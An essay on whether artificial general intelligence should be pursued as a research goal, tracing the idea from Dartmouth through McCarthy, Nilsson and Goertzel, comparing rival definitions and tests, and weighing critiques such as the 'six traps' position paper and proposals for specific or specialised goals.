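# Should AGI Be Pursued as a Goal, and When Is a Distant, Uncertain Technology Worth Pursuing?

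## What it means to make AGI a goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Earlier writers called much the same thing human-level AI. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a face-recognition system, is good at one kind of task. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI laboratories, have written AGI into their statements of purpose. Researchers have argued for decades over whether AGI is a good goal, and much of the argument applies to any technology that may be far off or may never come.

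John McCarthy, who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence", thought the field should state its goal. "The eventual goal of AI research is human level AI," he wrote in *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), the announcement of a talk at Stanford, and he observed that most research of the time had much more limited goals. Twenty years later, a sceptic quoted in the Guardian article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) criticised the laboratories pursuing AGI. He compared them to an Apollo programme whose engineers do not know how gravity works or how far away the moon is, but keep making the rocket bigger in the hope of getting there. He said that AI scientists who predict AGI are reporting their "personal vibes".

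McCarthy was talking about what a field should aim at, and the sceptic about what laboratories can honestly tell the public. Neither remark bears on whether anyone should build such a machine, given what it would cost and the harm it might do.

A person can easily give different answers to these questions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in his 2018 essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that general intelligence had always been the goal of AI researchers, and he did not object to it. He also warned journalists that people who say they are working on AGI may have no idea how to build it or how long it will take. Someone who agreed with him on both points could still want the work stopped, on the grounds that AGI would be dangerous whenever it arrived, or could want its budget doubled.

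Public statements about AGI also differ in whether they claim that the speaker is trying to build it, is close to building it, or has already built it. The first is true if the speaker really is trying. The second requires some grounds for estimating the distance left, and nobody can check the third without a definition and a test. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, made the second kind of claim in January 2025 when he announced that AGI was coming "very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), an essay attacking the whole idea of AGI, opens with his words. Listeners confuse these claims without noticing. Brooks described reporters who came across groups with "AGI" in their names, took them for a new push towards human-level AI, and concluded that astounding progress must be on its way, even though thousands of researchers had been working on the same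 problem for 62 years.

### From Dartmouth to the laboratories

The goal is much older than the term. McCarthy (2004) thought Alan Turing was probably the first to pursue it, in 1947. According to Brooks, Turing believed in 1950 that a machine could think as well as a person by 2000, and estimated that the work would take sixty programmers fifty years.

In August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and requested funding for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer. McCarthy and his colleagues started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems "now reserved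 for humans", and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these in one summer. As Brooks points out, they didn't explain what human intelligence is.

Nor did they promise a complete artificial mind. Still, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace back at least as far as Dartmouth the habit of treating human-level intelligence as AI's north-star goal, meaning a single distant goal that is supposed to orient a whole field. The early researchers certainly talked as if they had one. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", and expected them soon, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

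Their daily work was more modest. Many spent years on "blocks worlds", small simulated scenes in which a program reasoned about stacking coloured blocks. Brooks insists that nobody's ambition was to solve blocks worlds. Researchers chose them because they could use the tools they had to make progress on problems they thought would matter for human-level intelligence.

The ambition then faded. McCarthy dated the change to the 1970s, when AI "as an industrial technology with limited goals" appeared. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the same shift, from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" that were competent in only one area of expertise. The field also split into specialties, including planning, speech, robotics and vision, many of which set up their own journals and conferences. Computer vision alone came to have half a dozen major journals, one of which had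 published 2,080 articles by 2018. Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, complained that machine learning had settled into simple classification and reactive behaviour and had lost touch with the original goal of building complete intelligent agents.

It is harder to say how far researchers gave up the goal. McCarthy doubted that much of the short-term work would lead to human-level AI, and added that the people doing it did not claim it would. Brooks, who worked in the field for much of the same period, maintains that all of them were ultimately after general intelligence, however narrow their results looked. Both accounts are personal recollections, unsupported by surveys, but they conflict less than they seem to. A scientist can privately hope for general intelligence for decades while the field states other goals and grant applications describe other work. On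 both accounts, the work people did and the way they described it changed after 1970.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came out of this period. Few people noticed its earliest known use, in a 1997 paper by Gubrud. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that mutual deterrence would not contain. Gubrud used the phrase for the kind of AI he feared, which he defined as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human minds in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or work the way brains do.

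The term came up again, independently, about five years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative. "Strong AI" already had another meaning in philosophy, and it implied that other systems, such as a champion chess program, were weak, which seemed rude to their builders. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love the term, pointing out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has an entirely clear idea of what "intelligence" means, but he used it for the book. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates it to 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only after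 the book came out.

For some years, the term "AGI" was mainly used by outsiders to identify themselves. Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, explains in Fast Company Middle East that the added "G" was meant to attract people who "still want to do the big thing". The group was tiny. Brooks counted about twenty papers a year at its conference and 47 in the first decade of its journal, and judged that none of the work came close to engineering.

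Companies turned AGI from a small society's cause into an industry's goal. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and the company came to describe its long-term aim as "to solve intelligence" by developing more general problem-solving systems, known as AGI. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Read strictly, that mission concerns what happens once AGI exists and leaves open who builds it, but OpenAI has been trying to build it. A company's stated goal, unlike a conference's, also attracts investors. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reckons that the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment.

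### Competing definitions

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with human workers, much like the "employment test" that Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A fraction is useful because it can show partial progress. The drawback is that work counts only if people are paid for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report the objection that such a definition treats all other work as less valuable. They add that every definition of AGI involves a value judgement, because each reflects a view of what is worth building.

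Legg now defines AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who quotes him, objects that Legg has quietly changed the standard the two of them set a year earlier. Legg's definition is less demanding than the Charter's in that it covers only cognitive tasks. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable but only partly cognitive, so a system with no body might meet Legg's definition and still fall short of the Charter's, depending on how much of the economy's work is physical. But Legg's definition is also stricter in one respect, because "virtually all" allows far fewer gaps than "most".

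Other researchers define intelligence by how well a system learns. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, so already having many skills proves little. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, argues similarly in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better than they do.

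Two imaginary systems illustrate how much these measures differ. The first, the office system, does 90% of all paid work better than people do, through screens and robot arms, but needs thousands of examples to learn any new job. The second, the apprentice, has read little and can do almost nothing yet, but learns any new skill from fewer examples than a person needs.

| Yardstick | The office system | The apprentice |
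|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Meets it | Fails for now |
| Virtually all cognitive tasks (Legg) | Probably fails, since picking up an unfamiliar task quickly is something most people can do | Fails for now |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | Fails | Meets it |

The definitions also give different answers when applied to real systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser reports it, they treat generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived with the first good chatbots, even though they plainly did not outperform people at most paid work.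 The "coffee test", by contrast, requires a robot, because the machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

Choosing a definition of AGI is part of choosing what to aim at. A laboratory that wants to automate jobs and one that wants a system that learns quickly may both call their goal "AGI" but have good reason to run quite different experiments. The definition also affects claims about how near AGI is. In Business Insider's *AI companies that say AGI is close are using dubious definitions* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that companies were defining AGI in ways that made it look near.

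### Where AI stands in December 2026

McCarthy could assume that the goal was a long way off. As late as March 2025, more than three-quarters of the specialists surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025).

Eighteen months later, people were claiming that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally, "I do think we're there". Other specialists disputed this at once, as the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) records. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said much the same as Brockman. Neither man named a definition or test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

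The evidence on Astra is strong, and some of it bears directly on learning. The latest ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Its results therefore differed considerably with the software used, even on a single test of one idea of intelligence. Bach thinks today's machines still don't deserve to be called general, because they learn what they know by consuming vast amounts of the internet. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, has been working with Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

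## The case for naming the goal one actually wants

McCarthy and Nilsson argued for human-level AI at a time when the field was busy, useful and mostly working on something else. They wanted researchers to say openly that human-level AI was the goal, and to judge their work by it. Neither laid out the case step by step, but their writings contain the parts of it:

1. What AI researchers ultimately want is a machine that can do most of the things people need intelligence to do.
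2. Researchers can often tell which of two pieces of work does more to bring such a machine about, even if they cannot tell how far off it is.
3. When a field adopts an easier goal, effort moves to the easier goal, and few people work on the abilities that only the harder one requires.
4. Naming the harder goal points researchers to those abilities, attracts people who want to work on them, and starts discussion of the consequences early.
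5. The field should therefore name human-level AI as its goal, and basic researchers should judge their work by how far it advances that goal.

McCarthy stated the conclusion for basic researchers in a short manifesto, *The Future of AI* (2005). Nilsson asked for somewhat less. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he recalls wanting researchers to put more effort into general systems in addition to their work on specialised tools. Neither position implies that a company is wrong to build a specialised tool such as tax software.

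### Whether researchers want it

Brooks thinks the goal of human-level AI attracted most researchers to the field during its first sixty years. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, reject that goal outright. According to Nilsson, they argue that "human cognition is not in short supply", that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that matching people may be too modest an aim because programs already beat people at many things.

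The aeroplane comparison doesn't apply to McCarthy and Nilsson, who defined their goal by what a machine can do. McCarthy (2007) says in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that AI need not keep to methods found in living things. The point about supply is stronger. Nilsson answers that people will keep wanting machines that cost less than human workers, however many humans there are, and that scientists who want to understand the brain will keep building models of what it does. Both are predictions about what people will want, so they support the first premise but don't show that these wants are wise.

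Goertzel had other reasons for reviving the goal. In Futurism's *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI?*, he answers that human-level AI is a great intellectual challenge and could do more good than any invention except superhuman AI. Others on the same panel wanted to understand themselves, or to create "a singularity, perhaps". The organisers had asked for quick answers, so it would be unfair to read much into them, but the differences matter. Unlike someone who wants cheap labour, someone who wants to understand the mind has reason to favour machines that work as brains do. People who agree on the goal can still disagree about what to work on, and this is one of six traps that later critics blame on the goal of AGI.

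### How an easier goal takes over

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complains that many people redefined AI because progress was slow and there was demand for what researchers had already discovered. He says some of the new definitions rule out the field's own goal, human-level AI, because they leave part of the job to humans.

He meant the part where a person decides what matters. In what he called a bounded informatic situation, a person settles in advance which facts to take into account. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path from Newtonian gravity has chosen to ignore the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. In the common-sense informatic situation of everyday life, nothing limits in advance which facts may be relevant.

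His example is a physics exam that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected method is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody could list beforehand all the knowledge a fair examiner might need. A program that applies the pressure formula gets the expected answer, but only after a person has decided to measure pressure.

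MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments, was the same kind of success. According to McCarthy, it did better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not for patients, doctors, hospitals, death or recovery, so its users had to supply the common sense. Anyone who defined AI as expert-level diagnosis could have decided in 1974 that the goal had been met, and never looked for a way to give programs common sense.

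Chess research went wrong in a slightly different way. The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. Researchers were supposed to study it to learn about thinking, as geneticists study fruit flies to learn about inheritance. But competition and commerce shifted the focus to winning, and programmers found that they could win by having the machine examine enormous numbers of positions, with much less understanding than a human player has. McCarthy compared this to geneticists organising fruit fly races and putting their effort into breeding winners.

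In both cases, people picked an easier task because it was related to intelligence, and then rewarded success at it. The easiest way to succeed turned out not to require intelligence.

Nilsson gives a kinder account in *Routes to the Summit*, where he describes AI as an expedition up an unclimbed mountain. Some climbers gave up on the summit and decided it was nobler to use their gear to help people along the way. Later the gear became so good that more of them left for "green valleys", meaning problems in biology, business and defence. On this account, researchers left because their tools were useful, and few needed a redefinition to persuade them.

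Money had a lot to do with it too. Nilsson describes how, during the "AI winter", a slump in funding and enthusiasm in the 1980s, companies and government agencies paid for better databases, graphics and word processors, and researchers became content to add bits of intelligence to other people's systems. If funding changed first and the definitions followed, restating the goal will bring back few researchers unless it also brings back funders. McCarthy (1998) wrote in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that redefinition impedes progress "especially by students", and his claim is easier to believe about them than about established researchers. Students presumably learn which problems count as AI from what their teachers work on, and they choose a direction before they have a laboratory to pay for.

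Neither man compared AI with a similar field that had kept its original goal, so their evidence that the shift slowed progress is mostly testimony from experienced people. Some of the work on specialised programs may also have helped progress towards general ones. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson predicted that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Today's AI agents, which use search engines, calculators and other software, work roughly this way.

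### What a named goal is good for

A goal helps researchers choose problems by making them ask what is still missing. McCarthy asked what a robot would need to cope with the ordinary world. It would have to accept new facts without being redesigned, which he called elaboration tolerance. It would also have to withdraw a conclusion when new information undermined it, reason about the context it was in, and examine its own mental states. Someone trying to win chess tournaments would have little reason to work on any of these.

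McCarthy's list of missing abilities has held up better than his plan for supplying them. He favoured mathematical logic, and in a 2004 talk he asked whether "bigger neural nets" would be enough and answered no. The systems that now come closest to human-level ability are very large neural networks. But he also said that fundamental new ideas were needed, and today's networks contain new ideas as well as more computing power. Still, having a clear goal seems to have helped him more in identifying what was missing than in predicting how it would be supplied.

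Naming a goal also attracts people to it. Goertzel and Pennachin's preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* explains that a body of research had "kept a very low profile" and had never had a name, so they gave it one. A student who wanted to build general intelligence could then find others working on it. Brooks's remark about what drew researchers into the field also suggests that the goal attracts people, though it is one man's impression. A goal that attracts enthusiasts may also attract people who are too ready to believe it is close.

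Anyone who says that machines will do most human jobs should expect to be asked what the humans will do. *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984) discussed whether such machines would cause unemployment. Nilsson's later history borrows an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which human jobs are land and machines are a rising sea. As machines get cheaper, the water covers more jobs, while those still above it become more valuable. If the water covers every job, wages could fall below what most people can live on, though Hanson thought a small share of the new wealth would be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

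Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* suggests a remedy, which is for engineers to build robots whose relative strengths differ from ours. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties with different relative strengths can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The remedy is limited, because the gain may still be too small to live on. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* makes a gloomier prediction, that machines will be able to do many of the new jobs automation creates.

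It was useful to have these discussions early, but people can discuss an outcome without adopting it as a goal. Gubrud, for example, named AGI to warn against it. So early discussion is a good reason to name AGI as a possibility, but a much weaker reason to pursue it.

### Ranking projects without a ruler

An obvious objection to the second premise is that nobody can define the goal. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, argues that AGI is undefinable and unlikely ever to be a useful concept. If so, it's hard to see how anyone could judge work by it.

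McCarthy had an answer, although he developed it for the concepts that a reasoning program would need and not for AI's own goal. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest. It is nevertheless true, without qualification, that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. His other example is the welfare of a chicken. Feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it, even though nobody can say precisely what a chicken's welfare consists of. In the 2004 talk McCarthy wrote this as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

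Welfare(chicken, after killing it) < Welfare(chicken, now)

One result can be a bigger advance towards human-level AI than another even when neither advance has a definite numerical value. For example, a program that can revise its beliefs when it learns something new is closer to human-level than an otherwise identical program that can't.

The same example also shows the limits of this argument. McCarthy asks whether a chicken is better off living in luxury until its slaughter or escaping and risking starvation and foxes. He thinks there is no fact of the matter. The same is true of some comparisons in AI. The skilled but slow-learning office system and the unskilled but quick-learning apprentice are each closer to human-level in one respect, so a laboratory that had to fund one of them couldn't choose by asking which was closer to "human-level AI". The goal can rule out fruit fly races,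 but it can't settle every dispute between serious research programmes.

Designers of search programs face a similar choice. They can write a function that estimates how far each position is from the goal, or a rule that compares two positions and picks the one that makes progress toward the goal. McCarthy thought the rule might be more useful, though he labeled this as his own opinion.

The case for naming the goal does not depend on anyone reaching it. A doctor can use the ideal of perfect health to rank the results that treatments can achieve, though no patient will ever be perfectly healthy. McCarthy and Nilsson did not need this defence, because both expected success, but it matters to people who want to aim at AGI while doubting that anyone will ever build it.

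### Nilsson's employment test

Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, asks whether a test helps AI researchers make progress. A pass-or-fail test helps very little while every program fails it. Nilsson wanted something closer to a measurement, so his employment test gives partial credit for each kind of job that machines can do.

Foresight Institute reproduces Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, which includes computer programmer, dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, tour guide, and marriage and family counsellor. The coffee test would be a small part of one of them, maid and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's suggestion that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would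 ever automate all those jobs. Humans do all of them, so his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

Engineers could pass the test without building anything general if they wrote a separate program for every job. In his 2005 paper, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson therefore asks for general systems that people can teach to do any of these jobs. He illustrates the idea with an earlier challenge, which he dates to 1996, in which a robot must run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Its builders cannot foresee every errand, so the robot has to learn some of them on the job.

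Even with the loophole closed, the fraction is a poor guide to how far away the goal is. At least eight of the 22 sample jobs, including dishwasher, hand packer and small engine repairer, need skilled hands. If a laboratory spent ten years on robot hands that didn't quite work and then fixed the last fault, the score would stay the same for a decade and then jump by as much as 36 percentage points, even though the researchers had been making progress all along. A score of 60% also doesn't mean that 60% of the work is done, because the remaining jobs might all depend on one new idea or on ten.

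### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when researchers cannot reach the ideal, getting closer to it in some respects may make the result worse.

"The General Theory of Second Best" concerns the conditions that an ideally efficient economy would meet. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and also has a monopoly. An ideal economy would have neither problem. But a monopolist keeps output low to keep prices high, which also reduces pollution. If nobody can control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly brings the economy closer to the ideal in one respect but may leave people worse off.

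In the general version, a society chooses quantities x₁ to xₙ of different goods to make welfare F as large as possible, within a production limit Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. Let Fᵢ be the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Φᵢ how much of the production limit it uses up. At the ideal point, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i, so the rate at which people would willingly swap one good for another equals the rate at which producers can swap them. Now suppose some obstacle forces F₁/Fₙ = k·Φ₁/Φₙ, with k ≠ 1. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the best point still within reach will in general break the other equations too, even though the society could satisfy them.

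This could happen in AI with a medical program a little like MYCIN. The ideal program has common sense and works without a doctor checking it. Suppose a program treats 100 patients, gaining 1 point for each correct treatment and losing 10 for each wrong one. A program with common sense treats everyone correctly, but one without it gets only 90 right because the other ten patients have something its designers left out. Having a doctor check the program subtracts 0.2 points per patient and catches nine errors in ten.

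| | A doctor checks every case | The program works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Program with common sense | 80 | 100 |
| Program without common sense | 69 | −10 |

If nobody knows how to give the program common sense, letting it work alone adds one more feature of the ideal but lowers the score from 69 to −10. The numbers are invented, but the reversal requires only that the value of independence depend on whether the program has common sense. Every step towards the ideal would be an improvement if each feature were worth the same regardless of the others, but that seems unlikely for minds.

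A defender of the goal can reply that nobody has to approach it by collecting its features. In the table, researchers guided by the goal would work on common sense first and keep the doctor until they have it, a route that goes from 69 to 80 to 100. McCarthy's advice was to study *Drosophilas*, the domains that reveal most about how intelligence works, and these don't have to resemble a human mind. A chess problem doesn't. Nilsson also thought that researchers should pursue the goal in stages. He endorses Marvin Minsky's call for a graded sequence of problems, each solvable with methods from the one before, and connects it with Turing's proposal to build a program like a child's mind and then educate it. He also quotes a list of targets from Brooks that starts with the object recognition of a two-year-old and the language of a four-year-old. A machine with those abilities would score close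 to zero on the employment test, but it might still be the best thing to build next.

This is a good reply for research, where people can value an intermediate system for what it teaches them. It works less well once companies sell these systems, because customers have to live with the features the systems have. The employment test offers some protection here, since Nilsson counts only jobs that machines do "acceptably", which rules out a program that scores −10, provided somebody notices the score. The reply also assumes that researchers can recognise a good stepping stone when it looks nothing like the goal, which experiments on ambitious goals call into question.

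### No date follows

McCarthy argued as strongly as anyone for naming the goal, but he would not predict when the field would reach it. "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years," he told his audience in 2004. *From here to human-level AI* (McCarthy, 2007), the journal version of his earlier paper, repeats the range and adds that he would be inclined to bet on the 21st century. He would not give a date because he thought the field almost certainly needed new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. Nilsson also expected success "sometime in this century" and declined to be more exact. He had warned in *Routes to the Summit* that it might take another fifty years or longer.

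Their caution fits the argument. A researcher can rank two projects by knowing only which one is the bigger advance, but predicting a date also requires knowing how much work will remain afterwards and how fast people will do it. When Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence* that their field was focused on engineering general intelligence "in the short term", they added a timetable that needed its own evidence. A laboratory that adopts AGI as its goal for McCarthy's reasons can truthfully say it is trying to build AGI, but to say it is close, it needs the kind of evidence that McCarthy, in 2007, thought nobody had.

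## The case for several specific goals instead

McCarthy and Nilsson feared that AI researchers would settle for easier goals than the one the field's founders wanted. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) have nearly the opposite worry, that the field now has one grand goal, which crowds out better ones. The sixteen authors, from universities, research institutes and companies including Google, presented this position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They want researchers to pursue many goals, each specific enough for others to judge whether it is worthwhile and whether anyone has reached it.

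### Six traps

Their case consists of six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse, not that AGI created them.

In the trap that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the illusion of consensus, people assume they want the same thing because they all say they want AGI, so nobody argues about what the goal should be. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives an example. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has defined AGI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that it is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. A good trading program might meet Suleyman's definition without knowing any biology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement itself. People disagree about what privacy means,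 and because they do so openly, the disagreement has helped the concept keep up with new technology.

A vague goal can also make bad science worse, because hardly any result counts against it. One group of researchers described a model that linked objects with their visual context as showing "imagination", without establishing that it had anything like human imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues blame such claims partly on a confusion between engineering and science. An engineer succeeds when the thing works, but a scientist also has to show that it works for the proposed reason. Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, points out that a bridge that bears weight does not confirm the hypothesis that bridges understand gravity. Researchers also confuse trying things to see what happens with testing a prediction they made beforehand. If the prediction was only that a model would be "a step towards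 AGI", almost any result can confirm it.

Every definition of AGI involves a value judgement, even if it looks purely technical, just as any definition of health involves a view of what is good for people. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite this "universal intelligence" as an example of presuming that a definition is value-neutral. When a value judgement is written as an equation, few people notice that it is open to debate.

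People can also adopt goals for reasons that have little to do with merit, such as money, fashion or luck, a pattern called the goal lottery. For decades, AI researchers sidelined deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists. The same critics see the goal lottery in OpenAI's definition of AGI, which defines the goal by economic value even though it also has scientific and social sides.

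Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that will take more work to fix later. Developers similarly take on generality debt when they put off deciding what a system is for, on the grounds that it will be able to do anything. This makes the system hard to test, because engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and a system advertised for every environment doesn't have any. Governments can take on the same debt. Salvaggio mentions experts who want to use more energy now in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make this complaint most strongly in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that belief in AGI gives people an excuse to neglect other science and social problems they could work on today.

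In the last trap, normalised exclusion, the people who set the goal leave out most of those it affects. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, even though OpenAI's public definition is about the work that everyone does. The cost of computing excludes still more people, since even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that the big companies use.

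These vivid examples don't show that AGI makes science worse or more exclusive, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. Their case is most convincing on the illusion of consensus, because the conflicting definitions are documented, and on generality debt, because the trouble comes from generality itself. It is weakest on the goal lottery. Deep learning lost out for decades to expert systems, which were among the most specialised kinds of AI, so in that case the lottery favoured narrow goals.

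### Specificity, pluralism and inclusion

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specificity, pluralism and wider inclusion in setting goals. Suppose a hospital wants AI to help with X-rays. A specific goal would be for the program to pick out the scans a radiologist needs to read first, while missing no more than a stated number of urgent ones. Anyone could then check whether it had succeeded, or object that the hospital's real problem was a shortage of scanners. Pluralism would mean backing other goals too, and trying several ways to reach this one. They suggest spreading computing power more evenly among different goals and approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI, and they cite research that found variety useful when groups solve problems. Inclusion would bring in the radiologists, the patients and the people who label the training images, any of whom may know of mistakes the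 programmers hadn't thought of.

They object to assuming from the start that a research field needs strong agreement on a unifying goal, but they don't reject such goals on principle. In a footnote, they accept that strong agreement may become crucial in something like the climate crisis.

### Keeping AGI and defining it better

The opposing view that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take most seriously is that AGI is a good goal with bad definitions. In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues, including Legg, proposed grading AI systems by level, much as the car industry grades self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that this work eases the illusion of consensus, because it separates disagreements about goals from those about predictions and risks. It might also help with value-neutrality if the standards named the specific risks they are meant to address. They concede that they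 cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

They reject the view anyway, pointing out that people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single large vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. They recommended many specific goals as a way to avoid the traps, so if a better definition also avoided them, its conflict with that recommendation would hardly count against it.

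They also argue that no definition can undo the hype. However careful researchers are, the words "intelligence" and "generality" make the technology sound useful for countless needs, and people use that impression to ask for power and resources. Margaret Mitchell, another of the sixteen, told Tech Policy Press that the term AGI works as "a narrative for people to prioritize their own interests". This is a good reason to stop using the term but a weaker reason to give up the aim, because a laboratory could keep building the same machine under another name.

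It's also hard to tell how worried the rest of the field is about hype. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey in which AI researchers named their biggest worry. Only 5.1% of the answers concerned hype, but the answers varied so much that the most common one, malicious use, accounted for just 10.6%.

Their remaining reason is that technology should benefit people, and those who pursue AGI often focus on the machine and forget about people. If the field insists on an overarching goal, they would choose to support and benefit people.

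### A new north star

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also want the field to stop aiming at AGI, but they propose another goal instead. In early 2025, Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors and then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (the large language models behind chatbots), according to Fortune.

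Some advocates of specific goals start by denying that human intelligence is general. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player ever, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. These advocates conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. A goal modelled on humans is therefore not general, and it is also too modest, because there are useful things that no human can do.

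Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right, but few people who want AGI were asking for more than that fraction. Both OpenAI's Charter and Legg define AGI by things that people already do. Goldfeder and colleagues call such definitions inconsistent because they use the word "general" for something limited. This is a problem with the name, which a laboratory could fix by dropping the word. They answer that words matter when a field is defining its goal, because researchers who believe that humans are general may aim only to copy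 humans.

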